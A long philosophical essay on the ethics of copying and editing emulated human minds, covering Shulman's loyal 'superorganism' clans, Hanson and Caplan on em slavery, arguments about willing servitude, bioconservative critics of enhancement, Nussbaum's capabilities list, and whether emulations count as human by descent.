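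Suppose a clan plans to staff a police force with a million copies of one woman. It stages a different bribe for each of 1,000 copies, and they all refuse. The clan can then be 95% confident that she would take fewer than 0.3% of such bribes, so up to 3,000 officers could still be corrupted if each were offered one bribe. If 300,000 copies refuse, the limit falls to about ten officers, and at a hypothetical price of a dollar per copy, the test costs $300,000. But the test covers only the kinds of bribe that somebody thought to stage, and the officers all share the same weaknesses. A criminal who stole a saved copy of her mind could try arguments on it in private until one worked, then use that argument on the whole force.

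Officers who worked for years would have different experiences, and their values might drift apart. Shulman proposes that members agree to be shut down after a limited time, so that fresh copies made from the same saved state can replace them before they change much.

Loyal copies could also protect the group's profits without help from courts. Suppose ordinary minds produce 100 units of work for a dollar an hour, and a clan develops an edit that lets the auditor produce 105. As long as ordinary minds do part of the work, they set the price, and each edited copy earns $1.05, five cents more than she costs to run. A million copies earn the clan a profit of $50,000 an hour. If the edited copies multiplied freely, they would compete with one another until 105 units sold for a dollar and the profit vanished. Software companies use patents and copyright to prevent this, but Shulman expects far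 more piracy of emulations, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than software. Copies who share the clan's aims would not multiply beyond the number that earns it the most.

### Why such groups would spread

Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market, because once wages have fallen to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage lets one kind of worker outbid another for hardware. A government could ban superorganisms, but it might need emulated police to enforce the ban, and the most reliable police might themselves be a superorganism. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Countries with bans might then drop them to keep up, or the leading country might impose its values on them by force.

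Shulman illustrates the military danger with two powers that have weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever struck first would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own inhabitants. The self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, so the threat of retaliation would deter them. It would not deter the superorganisms, for whom the loss would be no worse than their everyday deletions, because they could replace the dead as they built new hardware. If their population doubled every month, it would recover in about 3.3 months.

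Archives would weaken this contrast. A self-concerned citizen whose archived copy survived the war might lose only a few minutes of her life and wait a few months to be restarted. But she would have to trust her government to pay for the hardware, whereas a superorganism's members would accept the war even if nobody ever restarted them.

Shulman concludes from this that a ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with billions of copies who never waver, and even assign one to watch each resident. That could produce a permanent totalitarian state. He also concludes that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution, keep anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, or limit the experiments and copying that might otherwise strip minds of human values. The outcome depends on whose saved state is copied to fill the posts.

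Such copies could also make treaties easier to enforce. Two countries that distrust each other could send teams of copies from both sides to look for banned weapons. Every member could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages, which leave little room for hidden ones. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that inspectors would not carry either country's secrets home. Shulman thinks that enough such agreements could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power able to control competition worldwide. He recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that any such power starts with humane values.

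### How much of this needs an edit

A clan could get loyal members by selecting, training, resetting or editing them. Selection alone might produce much of the loyalty. Some people already hold Parfit's view that psychological links matter more than identity, and they might not mind being replaced by a copy made the night before. Others believe they have only one life but would give it up for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as other copies took up her projects and commitments.

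Training could strengthen these attitudes, and even a selfish person would have a reason to want it. Suppose the auditor cares only about her own future selves, and she is about to become two copies, which she cares about equally. If each copy cares only about itself, they may fight over money or hardware, and someone she cares about will lose. She would therefore choose training that made each copy care about the other as much as about itself.

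Resetting keeps loyalty stable in copies with short jobs. A guard who starts every shift from the same saved state can't become disillusioned over the years, but a general who directs a two-year campaign can't be reset to its first day without forgetting it. A clan could break her work into short tasks and have each copy leave notes for the next, but this would somewhat impair her judgement. It could instead try to edit her so that she stayed loyal through two years of experience.

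Almost all of Shulman's argument therefore works without any edits. Willing deletion, staged tests, stable police forces and inspection teams need only a suitable person, copying and resets. Edits would matter mainly for members who must stay loyal through years of learning, and for the extra productivity that Shulman expects from experiments on brain software. But his proposal to observe loyalty directly in the software assumes that someone can read it. Engineers who can't explain the auditor's suspicion of a round sum probably couldn't find her devotion to her clan either, so they would have to rely mainly on staged tests to check loyalty.

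### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file that engineers could easily copy into every part of a large system. Hanson argues that values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. This is a good objection to editing loyalty into a mind, but a clan that starts a million copies from one saved state copies the loyalty along with everything else, without needing to know where it is stored.

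Hanson also points out a drawback of copying everybody from one template. The mind that does best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist, and there may be no way to combine what different specialists have learned. If a 5% shortfall is enough to lose a job, a clan that filled every post from one saved state would lose most of them. It could instead keep a separate state for each trade, all descended from the same woman. But after five subjective years of separate training, her soldiers and her auditors might disagree about what the clan should do, and resetting them to their saved states would preserve the disagreement. This limits how large a group with identical values can become.

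Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains without total loyalty. An em could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Farmers have long lived with a similar risk of starving if their land produced too little. Firms would probably favour ems who accept such terms peacefully, which requires much less than total loyalty. The clan would still need property law to stop outsiders from stealing or enslaving its members, and it would take little more effort to apply the same law between copies.

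This is convincing for an economy with reliable courts, but it has two gaps. Courts can't settle a dispute between Shulman's two armed powers, because neither has to obey them. And when a spur regrets what the auditor agreed to an hour earlier, somebody has to end her by force, which wouldn't be necessary if she were willing.

Hanson's weakest reply is that extreme loyalty would make minds less agile. He argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further would weaken some other ability. But evolution may instead have kept human loyalty moderate because teammates were often unrelated and could take advantage of anyone too devoted. Copies of one person would have less reason to exploit each other, like the cells of one body.

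Hanson's argument about scale is stronger. In nature and in human organisations, members of small groups share values far more than members of large ones, and even people with identical values can coordinate badly. Hanson later added to the post that workers in one trade will often be copies of the same highly trained em and so will coordinate "a bit better". He sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for groups the size of a trade or an army, which could still be very dangerous.

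### Caplan's docile slaves

Members of a superorganism obey because they share its aims, whereas Caplan (2016) predicts that most ems will be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He expects this because most people won't think of ems as human and owners will choose which brains to copy. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for their human owners.

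His economic argument is that slaveholders often offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know how much each slave could produce. If an owner threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill 90% of his workers. With ems, an owner could make a few dozen copies, see what they achieve when their lives depend on it, and threaten every other copy with pain for doing less.

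But even when an owner knows the auditor's ability, luck still affects her results. Suppose her hourly output varies by about 10% around her average. An owner who punished her whenever she fell below the average would punish her for half her hours. To punish her for bad luck only once in 1,000 hours, he would have to set the quota 31% below her average. If he judged her on 100 hours at a time, he could set it about 3% below. Threats would therefore work best in long stretches of uniform work.

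Speed also makes supervision harder. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compares em workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. A human owner who checked once a day on ems running at 1,000 times human speed would see them once every 2.7 years of their time. The owner could appoint em overseers, but McCluskey expects the overseers to sympathise with the workers, as human managers do.

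In a reply to Hanson, Caplan argues that terror can motivate even complex work when people can't quit. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists built Stalin's bomb quickly because failure could have meant death. Hanson had objected that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for high productivity, but Caplan says the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

Hanson reviewed the research on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, another Overcoming Bias post. He found that masters used pain mostly for simple work, such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. They gave more freedom, and sometimes a share of the income, to slaves whose jobs required judgement or who could easily escape or do damage. Other masters let slaves work off a debt or buy their freedom. Hanson expects harsh control to be inefficient for most em jobs because they would be complex.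 He grants that it would suit some jobs, and that if slavery were legal, copies of one enslaved em could fill them all.

Some of Hanson's history is wrong. He said slaves made up about 10% of the population of the US South, but the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the share ranged from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson also suggested that weak credit markets might explain why owners there didn't convert slaves into debtors, and Hansen replied that well-developed credit markets helped people to buy slaves. The correction about credit matters for ems because Hanson lists better credit markets among the reasons to expect less slavery in future. It also leaves Hanson with his other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, which supports Caplan's view of routine work.

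The economists Hanson and Caplan disagree most about personality. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson summarises Caplan's view that ems would be workers who never disagree with each other and get upset only when they disappoint their masters. Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em* and judged the book 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Caplan had properly assessed 19 claims and disagreed with 12 of them, or 63%. Hanson also disputed those 12 objections, and attributed half of them to Caplan's assumption that ems are like robots.

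On Econlib, Caplan argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources frightening them. He notes that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them obedient. Hanson answers in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and costly. In that case, he says, either the rebellions or the extreme docility would make slaves less productive than free workers.

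Hanson's dilemma is too simple, because selection might find people who are both docile and clever, and even a rare rebellion could be worth preventing if prevention cost little. But Caplan's best example, Stalin's physicists, doesn't support the idea of robot-like workers. The physicists were inventive people who were afraid, and a docile mind with little personality might never have built the bomb. Caplan makes a better case that employers could coerce talented ems than that those ems would lose their personalities.

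Hanson also argues that nobody would volunteer for the first, fatal scans without expecting their copies to be treated well. This expectation protects the first generation better than later ones, because a saved state can still be used after the promises made to the volunteer have lapsed. If the copies were also loyal to one another, an owner who broke those promises might face many of them acting together.

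### Whether happy servants excuse their makers

Most people would object to an employer who terrorised the auditor, but it is harder to say what is wrong if she serves gladly. The philosopher Steve Petersen defended creating willing servants in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He imagines a robot that enjoys clean laundry as much as people enjoy food or sex, and arrives at your house hoping to do some washing. He argues that it isn't a slave, because nobody forces it to work against its will. A retriever bred to love fetching isn't wronged when someone throws it a stick, and he sees no reason this would change if the dog were as intelligent as a person.

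In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen asks who would be harmed by making people who want to serve. He imagines a machine, the "Person-o-Matic", with one button that makes a person who loves laundry and another that makes a sculptor. He argues that the launderer can't complain that she should have been a sculptor, because the other button would have made somebody else. He adds that she must be free to reconsider, and that if she did, forcing her to continue would be wrong. He admits that he sometimes feels there is "something ethically fishy" about the idea, but he hasn't found an objection that explains the feeling.

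He limits his defence to minds designed from scratch, so it doesn't cover an edited auditor. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that she would have rejected. Her employer might reply that each copy is a new person who begins life with the desires he chose. But the employer can't consistently say this if he also defends ending spurs on the grounds that nobody dies, because the auditor continues in her other copies.

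If the auditor agreed to become devoted, Petersen's condition would not rule out the edit, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza would still object. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they propose that any artificial mind with human moral standing should appreciate its own worth and have time to explore and perhaps change its values. One of their examples is an artificial soldier who jokes with her human comrades and plans for life after the war, but who was designed to be eager to die to spare any of them even a small risk. She is willing, but she values her own life far less than theirs, even though their lives are worth no more than hers.

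Members of a superorganism are a harder case, because each would die for copies who would do the same for her, and none treats herself as inferior. Whether they respect themselves depends on what they die for. A copy who dies to stop a war might have good reason, but one who dies to raise the clan's profits by a cent values her life too little.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare two space probes that dive happily into the Sun to collect data. One was designed to want this. The other grew up, went to school, considered other lives and chose to become a solar scientist. Schwitzgebel and Garza believe that only the second owns its choice, even if the two are otherwise identical. By this standard, a volunteer whose beliefs made her willing to be a spur is in a much better position than a woman edited to be willing. Resets complicate this, because every spur remembers choosing her values but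 none has time to reconsider them, and the clan never has to find out what she would think after ten more years.

In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), Bales borrows a similar case from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is not, so her dean hypnotises her into becoming just like Ann. Most people would say that Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, although their minds are now much the same. Bales thinks even a servant designed from scratch lacks autonomy if its makers gave it its desires for their own benefit. In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), Bartek Chomanski argues that creating obedient minds of human ability is unethical. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski's reason is that doing so shows the vice of manipulativeness.

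In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), Schwitzgebel answers Petersen's point that nobody is harmed. Suppose two parents have a child only on condition that they will painlessly kill him when he is nine, so they can spend their money on other things. The child has a happy life, would rather have it than none, and would never have existed without the plan, but the parents still do something terrible. So it can be wrong to create someone on certain terms even if that person could not have existed on any other terms.

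Schwitzgebel doesn't object to humble work. He describes a custodian at his university who has cleaned the student cafeteria since the 1980s, likes the job, and reads and rides his motorcycle in his free time. The custodian could quit if his conditions got worse. Schwitzgebel thinks any being with human moral standing should be able to quit in the same way, and should be inclined to rebel if others oppress it badly enough.

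An employer could therefore also use the clan's staged tests to mistreat some of the auditor's copies in a simulation and see whether any refuse to go on. If they all submit, a firm looking for docile workers has found the saved state it wants, while a firm that took Schwitzgebel seriously would reject it. The tests would wrong the copies, and competition would favour the firm with docile workers. But an employer who has chosen or edited a woman so that she never objects can't excuse her treatment by saying she is content.

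### The member or the group

In some ways a superorganism behaves like one person. Its aims outlast its members, its archives serve as its memory, and it sacrifices some members to protect the rest. If the group is the human being, ending a spur is like losing a skin cell, and the war that kills 90% of the members is like a severe wound from which one person recovers.

Unlike a skin cell, each member of the group is a complete human mind who remembers a childhood and can say what she wants, including whether she wants to die. If the clan hurts her, she feels the pain and the other copies don't. Two spurs copied from the same mind on the same morning share all its memories up to that point, but an hour later neither knows what the other is thinking. Their common aims make the copies an unusually close family or army, but they are still separate human beings, like the members of any other family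 or army.

How much a member resembles a cell depends on how the clan made her loyal. Suppose someone takes her out of the group, gives her hardware and money, and tells her that the rest of the clan is gone. If the clan chose her for her beliefs about survival, she would grieve, but she would still want to find friends, argue about her opinions and practise her trade. If it edited her to want only the clan's success, she would have no reason to do anything. Schwitzgebel and Garza make a similar point about a robot butler who wants only what his master wants. If the master dies, the butler's desires have to be rebuilt from nothing, while the master would only mourn the butler if he died.

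The edited copy could still be in pain, so the clan would still owe her something. This would be true even if, as someone might argue, the clan has become the human being by taking over the purposes its members lost. The clan might also be a poor candidate for that role. If it exists only to win contracts and make more copies, it has fewer human concerns than the auditor had when she was scanned.

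## Arguments that an edited mind loses its human nature

A copy who wants only her clan's success seems to have lost something that made her human, even if she works better. Several writers on biotechnology have tried to describe what people would lose through changes of this kind. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls them bioconservatives because they generally oppose using technology to enhance human beings. Their opponents, the transhumanists, want everyone to have access to enhancements and wide freedom to choose among them.

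### What the critics want to protect

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama supports technology that treats illness but opposes attempts to redesign the species, which he fears would threaten equal rights. People differ in race, talent and wealth, so he thinks their equal dignity must rest on something they all share, which he calls "Factor X". In the definition that Walker quotes in *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Factor X is reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness together in a whole person, rather than any one of them alone. Fukuyama gives special weight to the full range of human emotions, because he thinks human purposes and values come from them. He expects that if people came to accept degrees of humanity, they would soon grade one another, and the strong would see less reason to restrain themselves.

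He also thinks human traits depend on each other. In a 2004 Foreign Policy article, he argued that people who never felt jealous would never feel love either, so removing a bad trait could destroy a good one.

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics when it wrote *Beyond Therapy*, is best known for an argument from disgust. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning, he suggested that revulsion can express wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them.

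In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass worries about using biotechnology to perfect body and mind. He values improvements that a person can understand as her own doing. A woman who becomes braver by facing danger knows why she is braver, but one who takes a drug for courage feels a change in which her own efforts played no part. He also denies that a good life requires an "untroubled soul". In a passage quoted in First Things' *More Cornerite Eugenics Apologetics* (2007), he says that people aspire because they feel a lack, and that they owe their closest relationships to being born, ageing, having children and dying.

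The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's end* that the value of an experience is relative to a species. A being with powers far beyond ours might have experiences that are wonderful by its own standards, but a person deciding today has to use human standards, which give her a strong reason to stay human. Agar directs this argument at "radical" enhancement, such as adding thousands of years to a life or making people far cleverer than any genius. He doesn't have the same worry about small improvements.

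The philosophers Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas object mainly to designing a person. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) considers parents who could choose a child's sex, height and other traits. He thinks people should treat such traits as gifts that nobody fully controls. His main complaint, quoted in Books & Culture's *Content & Context* (2004), is about "the drive to mastery", the wish to remake human nature to suit our desires. Defenders of enhancement reply that ambitious parents already push their children with tutors and training. Sandel accepts the comparison and concludes that such pushing is wrong too.

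Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, argues that choosing a child's genes is different from influencing her through upbringing. Parents who push a child towards music have to give reasons, which she can later dispute. If they had instead chosen her genes for musical talent, they would have imposed a "one-sided and unchallengeable expectation" on her before she could answer. He believes that people can see themselves as shaping their own lives only if nobody else controlled how they began. He also holds that equality requires any dependence on another person to be reversible, and a child can never reverse her parents' choice of genes. He makes an exception for preventing extreme evils, since a doctor can safely assume that the future patient would agree. He isn't sure how people would react to learning that somebody designed them, and admits that they might simply say "so what?"

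### Arguments about bodies and embryos

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* notes that writers usually limit the word "enhancement" to biomedical interventions. Kass wrote about cloning and drugs, and Sandel and Habermas mainly about embryos. Fukuyama and Agar come closer to emulation. In 2002 Fukuyama expected computers to come close to human intelligence but could not see how they would acquire human emotions. He was thinking of machines that people program, whereas an emulation would reproduce the brain activity behind the emotions. He would still want to know whether an emulation feels anything. He told Walker, in the interview *AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that it is a mistake to infer an inner life from behaviour that looks human.

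Agar argues in one chapter that the possible gains from uploading don't justify the risk. If a computer copy isn't conscious, a person who destroys her brain to make one has killed herself. This argument applies to the decision to have the scan, but it doesn't help the auditor decide which edits to refuse afterwards.

Anyone who extends these arguments to emulations has to decide whether a human being needs a living body. The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* starts from the claim that human persons are bodily organisms of the species Homo sapiens. On that view, even an unedited emulation is not a human person, so no edit can make her stop being one. A critic who holds this view can condemn the scan that created her, but has no grounds for saying that an emulation who can't grieve is less human than one who can.

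If human nature depends on mental traits, an unedited emulation has all of them, provided she is conscious, and the critics can distinguish between edits. Most of their arguments still apply on this view. Fukuyama says that a genetic endowment allows every human being to develop Factor X. The emulated auditor has no genes now, but her mind grew from such an endowment before the scan. Sandel could still call her talents a gift, since nobody chose them and the engineers who copied them did not understand how they worked.

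Habermas's argument is harder to adapt, because he thinks a person must feel at home in a body that she experiences as natural. For an emulation who can change virtual bodies every morning, a body is a replaceable possession. But Habermas bases this requirement on a deeper one, that a person's life should begin in a way nobody else controlled, and the auditor meets the deeper requirement because she was born.

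### Designed by someone she remembers being

Even on this reading, Habermas's objection needs to be applied with care, because an edited emulation is in a different position from a child who discovers her parents' plans. The emulation remembers being the woman whose mind the engineers changed. If the auditor asks them to make her less anxious, the plan is her own, and afterwards she will remember wanting the edit and can decide that her reasons were bad. Habermas accepts that even a genetically programmed child need not feel alienated if he makes his parents' aims his own.

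A firm that edits the auditor without asking treats her worse than parents who choose an embryo's genes. Habermas allows doctors to presume consent because nobody can ask an embryo. The auditor could have answered, so the firm has no excuse for presuming her consent.

Copying makes possible a case between these. The auditor agrees to an edit, but the firm applies it to a copy of her saved a year before anyone suggested it. The copy wakes with no memory of agreeing and learns that another version of her signed the form. She will probably understand the signer's reasons better than a child understands its parents' reasons, but she never had the chance to refuse.

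An edit is easy to reverse, unlike a child's genes. The auditor's dependence therefore becomes permanent only if her employer refuses to undo the edit, or if the edit stops her from wanting to ask.

Habermas also remarks that a clone would lose an open future, because his life would follow a twin's at a delay. This applies more strongly to a copy started from a state saved ten years ago, even an unedited one, because she could read how earlier copies spent those ten years, including whom they married and when they got tired of auditing.

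Critics accuse Habermas of exaggerating how far genes determine a life. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they wrongly treat his argument as a claim about causes and effects. Even if the critics are right about genes, their objection is weaker against edits to emulated minds. Genes influence an adult only through years of growth, but a firm can test an edit on a hundred copies of an adult mind and measure the effects.

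### Task copies, muted grief and engineered loyalty

None of the five wrote about the cases below, so the verdicts are inferences from what they did write. These inferences assume that emulations are conscious and that mental traits matter and bodies don't.

| Writer | Copies made for one task | An edit that weakens grief | An edit for total loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | Permits making them, but gives each one full human rights | Condemns it, unless it treats an illness | Condemns it |
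| Kass | Condemns them | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| Sandel | Says little about copying; condemns picking the most productive moment to copy | Permits healing; condemns adjusting feelings for output | Condemns it |
| Habermas | Permits them if the copy agreed and can still refuse | Permits it if she chose it | Condemns it |
| Agar | Says nothing | Gives her a reason to refuse beforehand | Gives her a reason to refuse beforehand |

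Kass has the clearest objection to spurs, copies who exist for only an hour or so. He describes a human life as one of aging, having children and being with the people we love. A spur will do none of these things and has only the memory of such a life. But Kass also appeals to repugnance, and that appeal would soon lose its force in an em economy, because employers would select people who feel no revulsion at being spurs.

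Under Fukuyama's argument, the spur has the same dignity as the auditor who made her, because she has every trait in Factor X. Ending her against her will is therefore as wrong as killing any other person. His theory of human nature gives a reason to forbid treating spurs as disposable, but not to forbid making them.

The objections to editing the widow's grief depend on which edit she accepts. If engineers raise her usual mood but she still becomes sadder when she thinks of the translator, she keeps the full range of emotions, shifted upwards. Fukuyama's theory gives no clear objection to this, while Kass would object that she no longer feels much lack of anything. If the engineers weaken her attachment to the translator, she loses part of the range, and both men have a reason to object. Agar's reasoning is also relevant to this second edit, although the edit isn't radical in his sense.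 The widow still loves the translator when she decides, and judged by that love, the contentment she would gain is worth little.

All five would oppose the edit for loyalty, or give her a reason to refuse it. In his interview with Walker, Fukuyama named compliance as something societies would want to engineer. He said labour camps and propaganda had failed to make people obedient because human nature resisted. An edit for loyalty would remove that resistance.

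Habermas says that treating somebody as an end in herself means leaving her able to say yes or no, and an edit that makes a copy perfectly loyal works by taking away its ability to say no. His argument applies even though much of his worry is about people at odds with the aims that others built into them, which a perfectly loyal copy never would be.

These arguments lead to different conclusions when a clan selects loyal members instead of editing them. If it chooses a soldier because she would die for her country and copies her a million times, she still has every human trait. Fukuyama's theory therefore gives no reason to object, and Habermas could object only if she lost the chance to reconsider. Sandel could still object, because choosing one woman's mind for a million posts is as much an exercise of mastery as changing it. His argument depends least on what edits remove, so it covers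 most of what employers would do.

If rights depend on mental traits, edits could also produce the graded society that Fukuyama wrote his book to prevent. When Walker asked him whether Neanderthals would have had human rights, Fukuyama called this a real problem and said that a human-like race whose minds stopped developing at age seven should arguably not have full human rights. By the same reasoning, a copy who can't disagree with her clan might keep her protection from cruelty but lose her vote.

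### Is human nature worth keeping?

Bostrom replies that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its "pedigree" or "causal origin", as quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*. It therefore makes no difference in itself whether the auditor got her patience from her parents, a teacher or an engineer. He also argues against accepting whatever nature gives us, since that includes cancer and dementia, which people are right to refuse.

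This argument defends edited minds against contempt, but not every edit. A copy who can want only her clan's success could become far fewer things than before, which counts against making her by Bostrom's own standard. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, a state breeds and drugs its citizens into contentment. Critics of enhancement often cite the novel, but Bostrom makes a similar point about it, reading it as a story about rulers who use technology to cripple people's minds.

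The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticises him for treating dignity as a quality without asking what it ultimately rests on. This is a serious gap for edited minds, because engineers could give a soldier perfect composure facing death by removing her fear, and she would look more dignified than a frightened volunteer who stays at her post.

In *Human nature and enhancement*, Buchanan argues against appeals to human nature. He says that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, so altering or even destroying it is not wrong in itself. Suppose the auditor checks invoices more strictly when the supplier has a foreign name. Favouring one's own group is part of human nature, as love is, but an edit that removed this habit would make her fairer and better at her job. It is hard to see why anyone should object to the edit just because the habit is natural.

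Fukuyama can answer that the habit may share its roots with her loyalty to her friends. Some evidence supports him. Drugs that restore movement have made patients gamble, and Jo Cameron's painlessness came with memory lapses. But drugs and mutations act widely, whereas a firm could edit one region and test against an unedited reference copy whether a good trait depends on a bad one. In the interview, Fukuyama called unanticipated consequences one of the most powerful dangers, because human emotions result from hundreds of thousands of years of trial and error. This is a good reason to run long tests and keep old saved states, but it doesn't rule out that some edits could be improvements.

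Buchanan also answers the worry that people who changed human nature could no longer judge what is good. He says they already have a conception of the good and use it to judge human nature. Fukuyama would reply that this conception comes from human emotions, so editing a person's emotions also changes how she judges. Buchanan is right that most edits would leave a person's judgement intact. The auditor who has lost her prejudice, for example, can still see why it was bad. But the widow whose attachment the engineers weakened no longer understands what was wrong with losing it, so somebody else has to judge that edit by the standards she had before. Her unedited copies are best able to do so.

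### Nussbaum's list as a test

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a way to say which human traits are worth protecting. She and the economist Amartya Sen judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum (2011) explains in *Creating Capabilities* that Sen uses capabilities to compare lives, without a fixed list or a minimum. Someone using his method could say that an edited auditor is worse off than an unedited one, but not that she has fallen below a minimum.

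Nussbaum (2020) draws a line by listing ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotional health; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relationships with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she calls them entitlements without which no society can claim even basic justice.

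Buchanan's criticism mostly doesn't apply to this list, because Nussbaum does not infer what is good from what is natural. She selects the abilities she thinks a dignified life requires, and prejudice and cruelty are not among them. She also wants to protect these abilities without requiring anyone to use them. A person who fasts still has the capability to eat well, but a starving person doesn't. In the same way, an emulation could switch off her sexual desire for a working year and keep the capability, as long as she controlled the switch.

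In the interview, Nussbaum describes a capability as internal formation combined with external possibility. An employer could therefore destroy the auditor's capability to leave either by forbidding her to go or by editing her so that she could not consider it. Laws against forced labour deal with the first method, and on Nussbaum's account the second is just as serious.

Her entry on the emotions includes being able to love people and to grieve when they are gone. It would forbid an edit that permanently weakened the widow's capacity for attachment, but it would allow raising her mood. It might even support treating a widow whose grief never lifts, because it also includes not having one's emotional development blighted by overwhelming fear and anxiety.

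A mind edited for total loyalty fails the requirement of practical reason, which is the ability to form a view of what is good and reflect critically on one's life. A loyal person can still meet this requirement, as a soldier willing to die for her country does if she can still ask whether it deserves that sacrifice.

Spurs do worst on the capabilities list. Its first capability, as quoted in Levine's *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, is being able to live to the end of "a human life of normal length". An employer might say that the spur is one hour of the auditor's life, which will be of normal length. But once the spur asks to go on living, her wishes differ from the auditor's, and she is protected under the list as a separate person. The employer would then have to offer her more time. Retiring her at a thousandth of human speed would satisfy the list only nominally, because another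 forty years of experience would take 40,000 calendar years.

The list has its own weaknesses. Levine complains that Nussbaum makes the state ultimately responsible for all ten capabilities, and a state whose economy doubles every few weeks might not last long enough to provide them. Some entries, such as bodily health, have to be reinterpreted for a mind without a body. Nussbaum has also applied her approach to animals, with different entitlements for each species, so a clan might claim that its edited copies are a new kind of being, for whom a good life includes no grief.

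The clan could not use this claim to justify the first edit, because the woman it changed had the capability and lost it. Later copies, started from the edited state, never had it. But Nussbaum applies her minimum to every citizen, including people born with severe disabilities, so these copies would still be entitled to the missing ability. The clan could easily offer it, since it has the numbers from before the edit on file. A copy who has never felt much for anyone might see no reason to accept.

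## Human by descent or human by traits

A clan that calls its edited copies a new kind of being needs a way to tell where one kind ends and the next begins. Biologists have the same problem with every species, because species change. Some philosophers of biology think an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestry, regardless of its traits. Others define a species by traits that tend to occur together and the causes that keep them together. The two approaches almost always give the same answer for living people, since anyone with human parents also has most human traits, but they can give different answers for an edited emulation.

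### A species as a family tree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains that species, unlike chemical elements, depend on descent. A species can exist today only if it or a parent species existed just before, and today's members came from those earlier ones. An animal exactly like a mammoth that evolved on another planet would not be a mammoth. In contrast, any atom with seven protons is nitrogen, wherever it came from, and new nitrogen could form even if all the nitrogen in the universe vanished.

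The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual thing whose parts are organisms. He compared species to firms. A firm can replace all its staff and products and remain the same firm, and a species likewise has no defining traits. The philosopher David Hull, in *A Matter of Individuality*, also treated species as historical entities, each located in a particular stretch of space and time.

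In a 1986 article, "On Human Nature", Hull used this to argue against the idea that all humans share an essence. He accepted that a trait might belong to every member of a species and to nothing else, but thought such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare", because evolution depends on variation. People who are born without legs or never acquire language are still biologically human.

Defining humans by descent is morally attractive because nobody has to pass a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Aristotle counted slaves as human, although he thought they could not deliberate. Anyone who made deliberation the test would have had an excuse to exclude them.

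On the lineage view, you belong to a species if its members produced you by sexual reproduction. Hull suggested one exception, for an artificial being that scientists built and that could have children with ordinary people. An emulation qualifies under neither the rule nor the exception. If biologists apply the rule strictly, the emulated auditor was never a member of *Homo sapiens*, and a copy edited for total loyalty is no less human than an unedited one.

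In *Individual Essentialism in Biology*, Devitt (2018) discusses the minority view that species have essences, which are at least partly inside the organism and probably mostly genetic. An emulation has no genes, so it fails that test too. He also discusses the doctrine that an organism belongs to its species essentially, so it could not leave the species and still exist. On that doctrine, an edit could not turn a human auditor into something else, only end her existence and create someone new.

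### Whether copying is a kind of descent

If ancestry matters, it would be odd to deny that the auditor's emulation has any. Wilson's *A (Not-so-radical) Solution to the Species Problem* defines a lineage as "a sequence of reproducing entities", which doesn't mention sex or genes. The emulation comes from a brain, its copies come from it, and each copy resembles its source far more closely than a child resembles a parent. Engineers introduce variation by editing, and firms copy some versions more than others. The population would therefore have heredity, variation and selection, which are enough for evolution.

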